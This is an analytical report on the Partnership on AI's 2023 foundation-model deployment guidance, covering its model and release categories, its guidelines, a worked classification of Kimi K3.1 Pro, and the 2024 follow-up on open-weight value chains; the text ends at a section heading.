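# Multistakeholder Guidance for Deploying Foundation Models: The Partnership on AI's 2023 Guidance, Its Independence, Authority and Adoption

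## Foundation models, safety guidance and the Partnership on AI

The *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* is a set of voluntary recommendations for organisations that train large, general AI models and make them available to others. The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include AI companies, civil-society groups and universities, published it for comment on 24 October 2023. Its recommendations depend on how capable a model is and how its maker releases it. Staff of several leading AI companies helped draft it, as did people from research institutes and policy nonprofits. The guidance is therefore a useful case for testing the common hope in AI policy that advice companies write with outsiders can carry more weight than advice they write alone.

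### What a foundation model is

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021), from Stanford University, introduced the term "foundation model" for any model trained on broad data that people can then adapt to a wide range of tasks. A developer first trains the model on an enormous body of text, images or other material, using a task that needs no human labelling, such as predicting a missing word from the words around it. Each error leads to small adjustments in the model's weights, the numbers that determine how strongly its internal units affect one another. Somebody then adapts the model to a purpose, either by training it further on a smaller set of examples (fine-tuning) or by describing the task in a written prompt. GPT-3, a language model from 2020 with 175 billion parameters, performed passably on many tasks for which nobody had explicitly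 trained it.

Bommasani and colleagues rejected the name "general-purpose model" because it hides the fact that such a model is unfinished until someone adapts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, nevertheless mostly uses the term "general-purpose AI" and treats foundation models as a type of it. The Partnership on AI's definition, on its web page for *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, includes the chatbots through which people use a provider's models but excludes applications that other firms build on top of them.

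A model provider, also called a developer, is an organisation that trains a foundation model and makes it available. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so few organisations do it. Far more adapt existing models. Suppose a small software firm sells doctors a tool that writes up their notes. The firm chooses the screens and the instructions, but the tool's command of language comes from the provider's model, and so do many of its biases and vulnerabilities to attack. The doctor has probably never dealt with the provider, and the patient certainly hasn't. Bommasani and colleagues argued that everything adapted from a model inherits its flaws, and observed that by 2021 almost all the best language systems were already adapted from a handful of models.

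This is the main reason the 2023 guidance addresses providers. The Partnership on AI cites their outsized effect on everyone else and the lack of regulation and shared practices for them to follow. But the choice has a drawback. As Bommasani and colleagues pointed out, it is easier to reason about the effects of a particular system on particular users than about a model that others may adapt to unforeseen purposes. A provider can test its model for bias in general but can't test the note-taking tool before it exists, so some of the work always falls to the firms downstream.

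### Why releasing weights cannot be undone

A provider can keep the weights on its own servers and let people use the model through an app or a programming interface. It can then watch for misuse, cut off a customer, or repair a fault for all users at once. Or it can publish the weights. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. (Many people call such models "open source", usually wrongly, because the provider has kept back the training code and data.)

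Publishing a model's weights lets researchers examine it directly, lets a hospital run it without sending records to another company, and lets developers with little money adapt it to a language that the large firms neglect. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that nobody can recall the weights once copies are in circulation. Hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take a model down, which deters casual users, but a determined user will find a copy that somebody saved or posted elsewhere. The provider can issue a corrected version but cannot make people install it. Anyone with some skill can also retrain the model on harmful examples until it stops refusing dangerous requests. The Partnership on AI acknowledges in a note to its recommendations that, after an open release, the original developer is in effect unable to shut down the systems that others build with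 the weights.

So advice about monitoring a model or withdrawing it from service suits a hosted model but is much less useful for a downloadable one, where nearly everything depends on what the provider does before release. This has become more pressing since 2023 because open-weight models have moved closer to the best closed ones. The February 2026 safety report put the gap at less than a year on prominent benchmarks, and by August *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) described it as only several months.

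### Who writes safety guidance, and why it matters

In 2023, AI providers mostly could not look up what the law required of them, as firms in a mature industry can, and this has only partly changed. According to *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, a summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* by the policy institute IISD, some risk-management practices are starting to become legal requirements in a small number of regulatory regimes. The 2026 report itself found that best practices for technical safeguards were still not established and that developers' approaches varied widely. Where no binding rule settles what a careful provider does, written guidance, which anyone may write, fills some of the gap.

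*Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a survey of ethics guidelines around the world, found 84 documents with principles for AI. Private companies had issued 19 of them, government agencies 18, academic and research institutions nine, intergovernmental bodies eight, nonprofits seven, and alliances of private firms four. Only four came from initiatives that belonged to more than one category. The documents were mostly statements of broad principle, written years before the 2023 guidance, and the proportions may have changed. Still, they suggest that multistakeholder guidance, which is drafted with people from several sectors, was rarer than industry-only guidance, which companies or their associations draft and approve alone.

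Each kind of author has a characteristic weakness. A provider knows its models best, but it also bears the cost of every test and delay that guidance requires, and it has an obvious motive to define good practice as whatever it already does. An advocacy group has no such motive, but it usually has no access to the models either. Academics may lack both the commercial interest and the operational experience. Governments can turn advice into law, though they move slowly. There is some evidence that the documents reflect these differences. *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 5)* (2021) summarises research on 112 documents, which found that private-sector texts covered fewer ethical topics and engaged less with law. A mixed group might combine the companies' knowledge with the outsiders' freedom, but it might equally settle on whatever no company objects to and publish that under a nonprofit's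 name.

Which of these happened depends partly on independence, meaning the writers' freedom to ask companies for things they would rather not do. Authority is a separate matter of how much weight developers, regulators or courts give a document because of its source. At its strongest, one of them accepts the document as a benchmark for reasonable care. Neither guarantees the other; for example, a group of critics could write a very independent document that everyone ignores.

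Adoption is easy to overcount because it can be confused with endorsement or conformity. A company endorses the guidance by praising it in public, and conforms to it by acting as it recommends, for whatever reason. Adoption means acting that way because of the guidance, which is much harder to establish from outside. For example, a provider that was already testing its models before release in 2022 conforms to a 2023 recommendation to test them, but has not adopted it.

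### The Partnership on AI

Technology companies started the Partnership on AI. *AI Partnership Launched by Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM, and Microsoft* (Parloff, 2016), published in *Fortune* on 28 September 2016, reported that five "tech giants" were launching a nonprofit to advance public understanding of AI. *Announcing the Partnership on AI to Benefit People & Society* (Suleyman, 2016) also named DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, as a participant. The Partnership's own pages differ on the number of founders. Its ten-year timeline, *Progress Through Partnership*, lists the five companies in Parloff's headline, while its older *Frequently Asked Questions* page counts six by adding Apple.

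By that page's account, the Partnership became a multistakeholder body in 2017, when six people from not-for-profit organisations joined the board. Data & Society (2017), a research nonprofit, announced that May that it was joining, and described the Partnership's goals as formulating best practices, informing the public, providing a forum for discussion and encouraging socially beneficial uses of AI. Universities and media organisations also joined. By October 2020 the Partnership had more than 100 members, and VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI due to lack of change* (2020) reported that over half were nonprofit, civic or human-rights groups. The Partnership on AI (2026) now claims more than 150 partners and calls itself a global, independent nonprofit. It added six partners in September 2026 and eight in October.

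Calling the Partnership a civil-society body on the basis of those numbers is contestable, and some of those who contest the label have been members. Access Now, a digital-rights organisation, resigned in October 2020 after about a year as a member. In its letter, it complained of an "increasingly smaller role for civil society" and said it had not found the Partnership changing the attitudes of member companies. Access Now also wanted an outright ban on facial recognition and other biometric technologies that enable mass surveillance, while the Partnership, whose members included sellers of facial recognition, had taken no position on whether anyone should use it. Terah Lyons, then the Partnership's executive director, told VentureBeat that changing industry practice takes a long time and that the organisation had been running programmes for only two years. Lyons cited companies' participation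 in a deepfake-detection contest as a sign of progress.

Rodrigo Ochigame, who had collaborated with the Partnership while working in an AI ethics group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made a harsher charge. According to *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (2021), he described seeing the Partnership make recommendations that "aligned consistently with the corporate agenda" by treating political questions about criminal justice as technical ones. VentureBeat noted, however, that the Partnership had opposed the use of algorithms in pretrial risk assessment, a position that goes beyond a narrow technical adjustment. Scholars have not always known how to classify the organisation. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), a comparison of guidelines, left out corporate policies with a few exceptions, including the Partnership's principles.

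None of this evidence concerns the 2023 guidance, which came three years after Access Now left. The nonprofit majority among the Partnership's members is also weak evidence of who has influence, because a membership list does not show who drafts a given document or who pays for the staff, and part of the Partnership's income has come from company dues. "Multistakeholder organisation" is the safest description because it means that several sectors take part, without implying that they have equal influence.

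### From the first meetings to public comment

The Partnership on AI traces the 2023 guidance to meetings of its Safety Critical AI Steering Committee in 2022. *Prioritizing Safety and Responsibility* (2023), a statement the Partnership published the following summer, dates the committee's formation to December, so the 2022 meetings can't have gone on for long. The committee's members came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, IBM, Meta, the American Civil Liberties Union, the philanthropic Omidyar Network, and research centres in three countries. Work formally began with a workshop that the Partnership hosted with IBM in April 2023. A working group drawn from several sectors met through the summer, and more than 40 institutions contributed in some way. The document was then titled "Shared Protocols".

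While the Partnership on AI was drafting its guidance, the United States government obtained separate commitments from seven companies. *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), which the White House released on 21 July 2023, announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed to test their systems for security before release, partly with independent experts. The companies also agreed to protect unreleased weights, develop ways of marking AI-generated content, and report publicly on what their systems could and could not do. The Partnership on AI welcomed the commitments and added that turning them into usable safeguards would require input from people outside the companies.

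Five of the seven companies (all but Amazon and Inflection) also had staff in the Partnership's working group. This overlap makes it harder to judge whether the 2023 guidance changed what companies did. If one of the five published test results in 2024, for example, it had already promised the White House it would do so three months before the guidance appeared, and the guidance may not have influenced the decision.

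The Partnership released the guidance in London on 24 October 2023, at its AI Policy Forum. It timed the release to precede the first international summit on AI safety, which Britain hosted on 1 and 2 November. In its press release, the Partnership on AI (2023) presented the guidance as a contribution to that debate and a complement to "single stakeholder approaches". The guidance was not meant to replace regulation. Anyone could comment until 15 January 2024, and the Partnership expected to publish a revised version that spring.

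## What the 2023 guidance asks of each type of model and release

The Partnership on AI published the 2023 guidance mainly as an online tool. A provider chooses one of three model types and one of four release types, indicates whether the release is a major update to an existing model, and receives a list of guidelines with suggested practices under each. A company that sells access to a frontier model gets 22 guidelines, while one still developing a music generator in-house gets five. Providers classify their own models, and the guidance sets up no outside check on their answers.

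### Model types, release types and updates

The lowest model type, "specialised", is for models with a narrow, well-defined task and little ability to do anything else. The Partnership's only example is music generation. "Advanced" covers nearly every AI product the public had heard of in 2023, including ChatGPT, Claude, Llama and GitHub Copilot. A provider should choose this type if any of the following is true: people would struggle to tell the model's output from reality; somebody could misuse it for impersonation, disinformation or a chemical, biological or cyber attack; it is useful across many contexts; or it works with several media, such as text and images. A voice-cloning model is therefore advanced even though it does only one thing. This fits the Partnership's stated aim of not treating size or generality alone as a measure of risk.

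"Frontier" models, in the Partnership's description, are general-purpose models that significantly advance capabilities compared with the current state of the art. Again, a single "yes" is enough:

- Are the model's capabilities significantly more advanced than the current state of the art?
- Does it use parameters or computing resources far beyond current standards, in a way that shows a breakthrough in large-scale training?
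- Is there evidence that it can learn by itself better than current AI can?
- Does the provider let it execute commands, or act directly in the real world, through a released interface or application?

If a model seems to fit two types, the provider should choose the higher one. The guidance names no specific frontier model and gives only "extremely large multimodal models" as an example. It lists GPT-4, OpenAI's most capable public model when the guidance came out, under "advanced", so the frontier type seems intended mostly for future models.

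A release is "open" if it includes at least the model's weights. It is "restricted" if people can reach the model only through a programming interface, cloud platform or app that the provider controls. "Closed" development means only the provider's staff and a few outside testers can use the model. A "research" release shares a concept, a demonstration or a fine-tuned version of an existing model that would need much more work before commercial use. A provider that plans a gradual release selects the current stage in the tool and returns at the next one, so several lists may apply to the same model over time.

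An update is significant if it drastically extends what the model knows or can do, creates new risks, or opens up new applications. Adding video to a text model or connecting a model to live databases would qualify. Ticking this box brings up a recommendation to go through the same list of guidelines again, but adds no new ones.

### The 22 guidelines

The guidelines follow a model through three stages of its life, with a further group on social effects that applies throughout.

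| Stage | Guidelines |
|---|---|
| Research and development (5) | Scan for new risks; practise "responsible iteration"; assess security vulnerabilities; produce a "pre-systems card"; set up risk-management structures |
| Pre-deployment (6) | Evaluate the model internally; have outsiders evaluate it; red-team it and share the findings; report publicly on its impacts and "key ingredients"; give documentation to downstream developers; set up safeguards against unsafe uses |
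| Post-deployment (4) | Monitor deployed systems; report incidents; establish decommissioning policies; develop standards for transparency reports |
| Societal impact (7) | Support third-party inspection; source labour responsibly; carry out human rights due diligence; provide feedback channels; measure environmental impacts; disclose synthetic content; disclose severe labour-market risks |

(Red-teaming means attacking or tricking a model on purpose to find its faults.)

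Under most guidelines, the Partnership on AI separates baseline practices, which it calls "suggested minimum practices to meet the guidance", from recommended practices, which go further where they apply. The list for a frontier model with restricted access contains 63 baseline practices and 42 recommended ones. For example, the guideline on labour covers people who label training data or check a model's output. As a baseline, the provider or its contractor should pay them above the local living wage, give them clear instructions, let them opt out of tasks and offer them a simple way to report problems. The guideline also recommends running a pilot before each project and surveying the workers about their conditions.

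That is a fairly strict minimum. Elsewhere, the more probing practices tend to be recommended rather than part of the baseline. A provider can meet the baseline without rewarding outsiders who find security flaws, telling the public how its internal governance works, or publishing regular reports on how people use and misuse its model.

In the PDF that accompanies the tool, the Partnership on AI mapped 16 risks, from bias, privacy and the treatment of data workers to disinformation, automated crime and help with biological weapons. Loss of human control over an AI system is not one of them. The Partnership notes that the map is incomplete, and the guidelines for frontier models include testing for "dangerous capabilities" such as persuasion. But a provider could follow every guideline without asking whether its model might resist correction.

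### How the list changes with capability and access

The number of guidelines in each of the twelve lists is as follows.

| Model type | Open | Restricted | Closed | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised | 10 | 11 | 5 | 8 |
| Advanced | 19 | 19 | 5 | 10 |
| Frontier | none | 22 | 8 | 13 |

The Partnership on AI describes the guidance as scaling up "for more capable models and more available release types". The counts bear out the part about capability. Among restricted releases, for example, the list grows from 11 guidelines to 19 and then 22. Availability is another matter. Providers do take on far more duties when they move from closed development to restricted access, but an open release, the most available kind and the only one that nobody can reverse, never brings more guidelines than a restricted one. For advanced models the number is the same. For specialised models it is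 one lower, because the open list leaves out third-party inspection, perhaps on the assumption that anyone can inspect weights they have downloaded. (They still can't inspect the training data.)

The guidance has no list of practices for releasing frontier models openly. Instead, providers should "initially err towards staged rollouts and restricted access" until they have established confidence in their risk management. Open access "may become viable" later, if somebody demonstrates adequate safeguards. This is well short of a ban, but a provider that publishes a frontier model's weights, probably the riskiest choice in the scheme, has no minimum practices to follow. A list might have looked like permission, which is a reasonable ground for leaving it out. Without one, though, the provider would have to borrow the list for advanced models, which has nothing on planning tests before development.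 The Partnership added more detailed advice on open models in July 2024.

The closed lists are short because they are based on the assumption that a model does little harm to the public while the public has no access to it. Even for a frontier model, the closed list has no guideline on external evaluation, monitoring or incident reporting, so it largely fails to cover a company's own use of an unreleased model.

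The guidance also has some oddities that the counts don't show. Making models and data transparent enough for third parties to audit is a baseline practice for a specialised model with restricted access, such as a music generator, but only a recommended one for an advanced model such as GPT-4. In the closed frontier list, the text under the heading about security vulnerabilities is that of the pre-systems card, so the list includes no security practices. This looks like an editing mistake, but it is an unfortunate one because theft is an obvious way for an unreleased model to get out.

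The Partnership asks for less disclosure about frontier models than about advanced ones, and the difference seems deliberate. Providers of advanced models should disclose details such as architecture and training method, and publish documentation of their datasets. For frontier models, the Partnership dropped the dataset documentation, made an exception for information that carries "sufficient risk of harm", and recommended an "incremental approach" to disclosure. Secrecy about a dangerous model can be justified, but it is also convenient for a company with commercial secrets, and the guidance leaves the company to judge which reason applies.

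### The most demanding guidelines

Three guidelines appear only in the frontier lists: responsible iteration, the pre-systems card and the disclosure of labour-market risks.

Responsible iteration means working up to a large model in steps. Before development, the provider should forecast the model's capabilities. It should start with a smaller version, test it for risks, fix what it finds and revise the forecast. It should then deploy the model in limited, experimental settings before any full release. These steps are all baseline practices for a frontier model with restricted access, although the Partnership on AI warns that the method is "emerging and less-explored".

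The pre-systems card is the most original item. AI companies often publish a "system card" when they release a model, describing the tests they ran and the risks they found. The provider writes a pre-systems card before the research begins and updates it as the work goes on. The card sets out the planned approach to training data, the tests and safety evaluations, the responsible-AI practices and the development team. It is useful because a company that has named its tests in advance will find it harder to drop one that goes badly.

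That only works if someone else sees the card. The guideline's summary uses the word "disclose", but its baseline practices mention only regulators as readers, and only "where required". Showing the card to independent experts is a recommended practice. A company could therefore write a card, file it away and still reasonably claim to have met the minimum.

The same guideline contains the safety case, a written explanation of "why the model is safe enough to develop". This is demanding, because the provider would have to make the argument before training, when it knows least about the model. But the safety case is a recommended practice, not a baseline one, and the Partnership does not say what should happen if the provider can't make a convincing one. The nearest baseline practice is in the risk management guideline, under which a provider should define when a model "should not be released",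 though the guidance does not suggest any such conditions itself.

The guidance on external evaluation is more substantial. Such evaluation is baseline for advanced models with open or restricted access, and for frontier models in restricted and research releases. The provider should give outside researchers controlled access to the model, address the risks they identify, adapt its release plans accordingly and keep a record of methods, results and limitations. In most of these categories it should also consult independent third parties to audit the model. For frontier models, the Partnership on AI added that evaluators need enough access, computing resources and time to work effectively before deployment. Without this addition, a company could give outsiders too little time to evaluate the model properly and still claim an independent evaluation. For red-teaming, the guidance recommends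 that providers of advanced models choose outside testers who are adequately independent and have an incentive to find flaws, and it makes this baseline for frontier models with restricted access.

After release, a provider should have a secure channel for outsiders to report safety incidents, and a way for its own staff to do so. It should notify "appropriate regulators and partners of critical incidents according to established criteria". The Partnership also recommends contributing anonymised data to shared incident databases. It acknowledges in a note that baseline practices for incident reporting are still emerging.

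Decommissioning means deciding in advance when to withdraw a model. The provider of a hosted model should have criteria for restricting it to fewer uses, suspending it while engineers fix a fault, and retiring it for good. Decommissioning is much weaker for open models, since the provider can only stop hosting the weights or change the licence.

The guideline on disclosing labour-market effects applies only to frontier models with restricted access. The provider should consult experts and affected communities in setting thresholds for when the likely effects on jobs are severe enough to disclose. It should then assess its model and share its findings and methods. Companies have no obvious commercial reason to announce that their products may put many people out of work, so this guideline is perhaps the best evidence in the text that the drafters were willing to make requests companies would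 not welcome. But the company chooses the thresholds, and the guideline covers only measurement and disclosure. Mitigation appears only among the recommended practices, as a subject for collaboration.

For several frontier guidelines, including those on evaluation, the Partnership named the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, as a source of further work. Although outsiders helped write the guidance, it therefore leaves some of the technical detail to an industry body.

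### A worked example: Kimi K3.1 Pro

Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shows how much can depend on the choice of model type. According to Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), Moonshot released the model through its API on 23 October 2026 and promised to publish the full weights by 4 November.

The model is far too versatile to count as specialised. Kimi's launch post advertises coding, 3D design and financial research, and the download page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, lists images as well as text among the model's inputs. Either fact would be enough to class it as advanced. It also has clear potential for misuse. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data because it was going to publish the weights. Moonshot measured the effect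 with an in-house test in which a model has to exploit real software flaws. A version trained with that material succeeded on 90.5% of the tasks, the released version on 81%, and its predecessor, K3, on 33.3%.

Whether Kimi K3.1 Pro is also a frontier model depends on the four criteria for that type. It does not meet the capability criterion, which requires a model to be significantly ahead of the state of the art. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models on an index that Artificial Analysis designed to track progress over time. On 3 December 2026 Kimi scored 337, while the best publicly available closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. A closed model had first reached Kimi's level 93 days earlier. Kimi ranked higher on another Artificial Analysis index, cited by Willison, where it was second only to Claude Opus 5.5 at launch. It came 13th overall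 on Agent Arena, a leaderboard based on real users' sessions with AI agents, according to *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026), a report on a Chinese technology site. If this criterion is read literally, hardly any model could meet it for long, because a model that beats all its rivals becomes the state of the art on the day of its release.

Size is harder to judge. K3.1 Pro builds on K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters and was the largest open model when it came out in July, according to *Kimi K3全面开源*, a Chinese news report from 澎湃新闻. But the criterion concerns current standards in general, and closed providers rarely publish their parameter counts. Moonshot also said that it had trained K3 with limited computing power, and that new techniques had produced about 2.5 times as much intelligence from each unit of computing power. Those techniques may well be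 a breakthrough in training, but they reduce the computing power needed, and the criterion applies to models that use far more. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, noted that the launch post for the newer model does not mention computing power. An outsider would probably answer no, without much confidence.

The guidance does not define self-learning. Kimi's launch post describes a test in which K3.1 Pro kept revising a program that controls a simulated human body. The figure initially collapsed within seconds, but eventually walked for 11.2 seconds. The model was improving the program rather than itself, and nothing in the post suggests an ability that other current models lack, so K3.1 Pro does not meet this criterion either.

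K3.1 Pro does meet the criterion for real-world action, because Moonshot lets it execute commands through Kimi Work, a released desktop application. Kimi advertises on its product page that the application runs Python code in the background, carries out scheduled tasks and clicks through websites to complete multi-step jobs. The application asks for permission before it changes a user's files or runs code in the user's folders, but the criterion makes no exception for actions that a person approves. A model needs to meet only one criterion to count as a frontier model, so Kimi K3.1 Pro qualifies.

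Moonshot could object that the drafters can't have meant to count K3.1 Pro as a frontier model. It does not fit the general description of one, and the same reading would also make a mediocre model with a web browser a frontier model. The objection is fair, and a provider could choose "advanced" in good faith because of it. But the tool's instructions are to choose the higher type in doubtful cases, so the stricter answer, "frontier," follows the text more closely.

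If K3.1 Pro is an advanced model, Moonshot could publish the weights at once and would have 19 guidelines to follow, with 47 baseline practices. Under the guidance, Moonshot should publish a licence that prohibits harmful applications, and test before release whether people could defeat the safeguards by retraining the model. It should also build in safety features that others can't easily remove, although the guidance gives no method for this.

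If K3.1 Pro is a frontier model, 22 guidelines with 63 baseline practices apply, and Moonshot should have started with restricted access. It would have needed a pre-systems card before the research began, a period in limited, experimental settings, and an assessment of severe labour-market risks. It should also have established confidence in its risk management before publishing the weights. Whether or not K3.1 Pro is a frontier model, it counts as a significant update to K3, if only because its hacking score jumped, so Moonshot should have gone through the relevant guidelines again even if it had already done so for K3.

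Moonshot restricted access for the first 12 days. Raschka dates the publication of the weights to 4 November. The guidance sets no minimum period for a staged rollout and no test of when confidence is high enough, so it is unclear whether 12 days qualifies. Moonshot could cite the removal of hacking material as a safeguard, but a critic could reply that the model still solved 81% of the tasks.

Moonshot had its own release principle. Maier reported that the company did not want open weights to extend what AI can do in cyberattacks, and that it said K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. The argument for such a rule is that a model adds little danger if people can already use a stronger one. But the provider of a closed model can cut off an abuser, which Moonshot can't do with a downloaded copy. Another weakness, which the guidance's capability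 criterion shares, is that the rule measures a model against its rivals. As closed models improve, both therefore allow the open release of increasingly capable models, regardless of the harm they could do.

### Whether an outsider could judge compliance

Apart from cross-references, the lists of practices contain no figures. They set no computing threshold for frontier models, no minimum number of outside evaluators or days of evaluation, and no deadline for reporting an incident. Some practices do have a set order, such as the pre-systems card, which should come before research begins, and external evaluation, which should come before deployment. The closest thing to a numerical standard is the local living wage, which an outsider can look up.

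The phrase "as appropriate" is common in the lists for specialised models and research releases. It appears six times in the list for specialised research releases, even in baseline practices such as publishing the model's key ingredients. It appears only once in the list for frontier models with restricted access, in a recommended practice. The flexibility in that list comes from adjectives instead: cybersecurity standards should be "comprehensive", testing "rigorous", evaluators' access "sufficient" and red-teamers' independence "adequate".

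Suppose a provider gives two academics a week with a frontier model before launch. The provider considers a week sufficient, but the academics say they had time to test only a fraction of what worried them. The guidance gives them no way to settle the disagreement. Incident reporting has a similar problem, since the guidance does not specify who should set the "established criteria" for a critical incident. In practice, the provider would probably set them. The provider also sets the threshold for labour-market disclosure, and so helps to write the standard for judging its own conduct.

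On a generous reading, about 15 of the 63 baseline practices for a frontier model with restricted access would be visible outside the company, such as published terms of use, a channel for complaints or a report on environmental impacts. The rest happen internally, so outsiders would have to take the provider's word for them. Even a visible practice can be hard to judge. For example, the "key ingredient list" *can* include the model's computing power, parameters, architecture and approach to training data, so a provider that left out most of these might still claim to have published one.

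The Partnership on AI anticipated this criticism. It describes the guidelines as a framework for further collective work and "not intended as a comprehensive set of instructions for implementation". That position is reasonable, because in 2023 nobody had a settled method for auditing a foundation model, as the Partnership points out in several notes, and a precise threshold might have been wrong or soon out of date. But the Partnership also calls the guidelines a "normative baseline" and labels some practices as the minimum for meeting them. A minimum is of limited use if a provider and its critics can't agree on whether the provider has met it. The Partnership hoped that other organisations would develop more specific guidance and tools from the framework, and promised to offer "tactical options" for applying the main guidelines.

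## Revisions in 2024 and the state of the guidance today

Public comments on the 2023 guidance persuaded the Partnership on AI that advice for model providers alone was not enough. *Developing General Purpose AI Guidelines* (2024), its blog post from November, explains that other organisations share responsibility for safety as models become easier to obtain and adapt. In response, the Partnership added a report on open-weight models in July 2024 and three checklists in November, rather than rewriting its 22 guidelines.

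The Partnership on AI did not say, in that post or on its website for the guidance, how many comments it had received or who sent them. An outsider therefore can't tell whether companies asked for weaker practices or critics asked for stronger ones, or whose requests it adopted.

### Who does what around an open-weight model

On 11 April 2024 the Partnership held an in-person workshop with GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where developers share code. Three months later, Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang (2024) published the results in *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*. They thanked 28 people by name, including staff of Microsoft, IBM, the American Civil Liberties Union and Thorn, a nonprofit that works against child sexual abuse. GitHub, which co-hosted the workshop, was also one of the hosting services whose duties were under discussion. It wrote in *Advancing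 responsible practices for open source AI* (2024) that policymakers often understand closed, integrated AI systems better than open ones built by many contributors, and that it hoped the report would help.

The "value chain" is the set of organisations involved from a model's training to its use. Chip and cloud companies supply computing power, and data providers supply text and images. The model provider trains the model and publishes the weights, which hosting services such as Hugging Face make available. Adapters fine-tune the model, application developers build products with it, and app stores and social networks distribute the results to users. Evaluators may be involved at several points. The authors warn that the order varies and that one firm may play several parts. What an organisation can do matters more than its label. For example, a hosting service that runs models for its visitors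 can monitor their use, much as an application developer can, but one that only offers downloads can't.

The authors also distinguish misuse, which is deliberate, from reckless use, which comes from poor information or judgement. Better documentation may prevent a hospital from using a model for something it does badly, but it will not stop someone from deliberately removing the safeguards. To address misuse, they look partly to measures outside AI, such as security protocols in biological laboratories.

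Srikumar and colleagues list 15 mitigations, many taken from the 2023 guidance, and assign them to four kinds of actor. A supporting actor is one that should consider a mitigation, adapt it or help with it.

| Stage | Mitigation | Lead | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent | Source and filter training data responsibly | Providers | Adapters |
| Prevent | Evaluate safety and misuse, internally and externally | Providers | Adapters, application developers |
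| Prevent | Disclose AI-generated content | Providers, application developers | |
| Prevent | Give downstream developers guidance and tools | Providers | Adapters |
| Prevent | Publish a licence that prohibits harmful uses | Providers | |
| Prevent | Moderate hosted models | Hosting services | |
| Prevent | Add safeguards for particular uses | Adapters, application developers | |
| Prevent | Release in stages | Providers | |
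| Prevent | Build in durable safeguards | Providers | Adapters |
| Prevent | Attach digital signatures or "fingerprints" | Providers | |
| Detect | Monitor misuse and user feedback | Providers, application developers | Adapters, hosting services |
| Detect | Open channels for reporting incidents | Providers, hosting services, application developers | Adapters |
| Respond | Enforce consequences for violations | Hosting services, application developers | |
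| Respond | Plan for decommissioning and incidents | Providers, hosting services | Adapters |
| Respond | Develop and follow transparency-reporting standards | Providers, hosting services, application developers | |

The allocation was meant to spread responsibility, but providers still lead on 12 of the 15 measures. Adapters lead on only one, although fine-tuning is the usual way to remove a model's safeguards. The paper calls the allocation an "initial workshop consensus" and leaves open which actors are best suited to which measures. The focus on prevention is easier to defend, since little can be done once a model's weights are released.

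### One harm along the chain: intimate imagery

The paper's main example is non-consensual intimate imagery, such as a fake nude of a real person. A provider can screen harmful material out of an image model's training data. For child sexual abuse material, the paper recommends comparing the data with databases of known images, reporting matches to the authorities, and keeping pictures of children separate from adult sexual content so that the model is less able to combine them. The provider or an adapter can also add a filter that blocks intimate images. A hosting service can remove uploaded versions of the model that are tailored to producing such images. An application developer can detect attempts to make them and give users a way to report them, and a social network can limit the spread of any that are still produced.

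If the offender downloads the model and runs it on a home computer, no application developer is there to notice the misuse, and the offender can switch off the filter. Screening the training data still helps, but only until an adapter fine-tunes the model on new images. That leaves the hosting service, which could act only before the download, and the social network, which gets involved only after the image exists. Social networks appear on the map, but none of the 15 mitigations lists them as a lead or supporting actor. The paper acknowledges that the available measures depend on the incident, and cites research suggesting that responsibility can get lost among so many organisations.

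### The limits the authors admit

Each of the 15 entries also describes its difficulties. For example, usually only the rights holder or a delegate can enforce a licence that prohibits harmful uses, and they may not have the money to do so. Such a licence also conflicts with the open-source norm of leaving users free to choose their purposes, so a strict one could drive people to a less restricted model that may be less safe.

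Technical measures have similar weaknesses. According to the paper, nobody could embed a watermark directly in a language model's weights in 2024. A provider could add one as the model generated text, but anyone running a downloaded copy could leave out that step. Safeguards meant to survive fine-tuning, including "self-destructing" models that would stop working if tampered with, were still in early research. Even a staged release might fail, because the weights could leak while access was still restricted.

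The guidance's most important admission was that nobody had yet set out the risk thresholds that might weigh against an open release. It could therefore advise providers to evaluate their models carefully, but not on what result should stop them from publishing the weights.

This candour helps a provider decide what is worth paying for, but the wording is weaker. Many entries describe what providers "can" or "could" do, and the 2023 division between baseline and recommended practices is gone. A provider that ignored half of the entries could therefore say it had merely chosen among options.

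### The three checklists of November 2024

On 26 November 2024 the Partnership on AI published checklists for three of the twelve combinations of model and release: frontier models with restricted access, advanced models with open access, and frontier models in closed development. It presented them as a more accessible form of the guidance, but their substance also differs from the website's.

Under the Partnership on AI's restricted checklist, a model "could be considered" frontier if it meets "at least some" of the four criteria, while the website requires only one. Kimi K3.1 Pro meets only the criterion for real-world action, so it is a frontier model under the website's wording but a debatable case under the checklist's. The July report supports the website's stricter reading, because Srikumar and colleagues cited the ability to execute commands as a reason to start with restricted access.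 The Partnership has left both wordings in place.

The Partnership on AI's open checklist is a bigger departure, because it largely reprints the July report's map and 15 mitigations instead of the 19 guidelines that the website generates for the same combination. It gives open-model providers a clearer picture of what others in the chain can do, but it omits several of the 2023 requests, including a living wage for data workers, human rights due diligence and the measurement of environmental impacts. These were among the requests with the least obvious commercial benefit to a provider. Nothing suggests that the Partnership meant to abandon them, since they remain on the website, but a company that follows the checklist could now reasonably believe it had covered everything.

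### Frontier models that stay inside the company

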